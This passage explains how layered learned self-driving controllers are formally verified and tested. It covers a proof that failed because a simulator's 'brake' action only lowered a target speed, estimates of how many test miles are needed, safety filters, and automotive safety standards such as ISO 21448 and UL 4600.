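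*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that this kind of step-by-step analysis is limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, while modern motion planners have millions. It therefore proposes leaving the large planner unverified and placing a small, verified tracking controller beneath it. The tool can then prove that the car stays close to a proposed path from a range of starting positions, and check whether the region it stays within is safe. Unlike in most hierarchical agents, the upper level may propose anything, and the safety argument depends on the lower level.

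### A proof that did not match the simulator

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) connects a mathematical proof to a trained driving network. In the scenario it studies, the ego vehicle and one other car share a single lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment within physical limits, and the ego vehicle reacts at least once in every fixed interval. Braking power and reaction time may both vary.

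When the ego vehicle is behind, the rule proved safe is much like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), except that it uses the acceleration the car has chosen instead of the largest possible. At 30 m/s with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², choosing to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second raises the stopping distance from 75 to 116 metres. If the rule holds at one decision, a safe choice is always available at the next, so the proof covers a trip of any length.

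The same rule can be used to filter actions on the road or to test the network beforehand. Prebet and colleagues used it to test an agent for highway-env that chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. They first found that the proof did not apply to the agents they had been given. In the written specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the simulator's default set-up it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" sets the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates.

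This fault is in how the two levels connect. The upper level could choose "brake" exactly when the proof requires it, and the car could still speed up towards a slower vehicle. Verifying each level separately, using the ordinary meaning of "brake", would miss the problem. A contract must therefore describe what the lower level does in response to a command, not what the command's name suggests.

Prebet and colleagues removed the layer by training a new network whose three choices set the acceleration directly. They analysed it in 3.6 hours and found it unsafe. In the simulator's default traffic, 538 of the situations they found ended in a crash, including one that braking would have avoided. An improved network also failed, with 4,852 crashes. These numbers count dangerous situations and do not show how often a car would meet them. The main benefit of a systematic search is that it can find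 dangerous situations that ordinary test drives miss.

### How many miles would testing take?

If proof is out of reach, engineers can test. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to match human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate per mile is $\lambda$, the chance of no deaths in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

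$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles},$$

or 442 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, and a change to the software would raise the question of whether the earlier miles still count.

Simulating 442 million kilometres would cost about $2,200 at GIGAFLOW's stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres. The simulation would show how the agent drives among simulated road users, but not how often it would kill someone on a real road.

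Testing the levels separately does not by itself reduce the total test mileage. Either a dangerous decision or a badly executed one can cause a crash, so both levels have to work. If a team allowed each level to cause deaths at half the rate of human drivers, each would need 550 million failure-free miles, twice the distance needed to test the complete car.

Likewise, in the overtaking example, about 1,000 complete overtakings without a failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the sequence succeeds at least 99.7 per cent of the time. To show this by testing the three manoeuvres separately, the team must show 99.9 per cent success for each. That takes about 3,000 failure-free trials of each manoeuvre, or 4,100 of each if the 95 per cent confidence is to cover all three results together.

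Testing manoeuvres separately takes fewer trials when they recur in many combinations. Five manoeuvres can form 125 sequences of three. Testing each sequence 1,000 times would take 125,000 trials, while testing the five manoeuvres thoroughly enough to cover all the sequences would take about 23,000. This reduction depends on the contracts being compatible, and on tests that search for the worst permitted starting conditions instead of sampling them at random.

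Separate tests also avoid uneventful driving. At 120 km/h, a car that changes lanes every eight kilometres does so once every four minutes, and each lane change takes about eight seconds. A test track or simulator can run the lane changes back to back and cover the same number in about a thirtieth of the time. These tests don't measure the risks between lane changes.

The largest reduction in testing comes from a safety filter that can prevent a crash when the driving policy makes a mistake. Suppose the policy makes a potentially fatal mistake at most once in 10,000 miles, and the filter misses at most one such mistake in 10,000. If these failures are independent, deaths occur at most once in 100 million miles. The team could support the first figure with 30,000 miles free of such mistakes and the second with 30,000 staged mistakes that the filter catches. But the failures are unlikely to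 be independent if both components rely on the same cameras, because neither can respond to a vehicle that the cameras miss. A flat driver can use the same filter, so this reduction is not an advantage of hierarchy.

### What standards and rules ask for

Under current standards, manufacturers mostly have to justify their own safety argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor misreads a scene or an algorithm can't handle it. Developers have to find the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known risks, and give evidence that the unknown ones are acceptably rare. For a layered driver, one triggering condition would be a manoeuvre that ends in a state from which the next manoeuvre isn't permitted to start.

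ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the learned component, suitable data, tests and an argument that connects them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. Manoeuvre contracts could form part of such an argument, but the manufacturer would still have to defend the contracts' assumptions about other drivers and perception.

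UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping regulation on which Abdelhamid and colleagues modelled their scenarios, requires a vehicle in such situations to avoid the collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid. Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety work and tests on a track and on the road. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring after release.

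None of these documents appears to set a different test for a layered learned driver than for a flat one. The closest provision is in ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It allows engineers to divide a strict safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components, each of which can then meet a less strict one. This suits a driving policy with a separate filter, because either can prevent the accident, but not a high-level policy and a low-level controller that must both work for the car to be safe.
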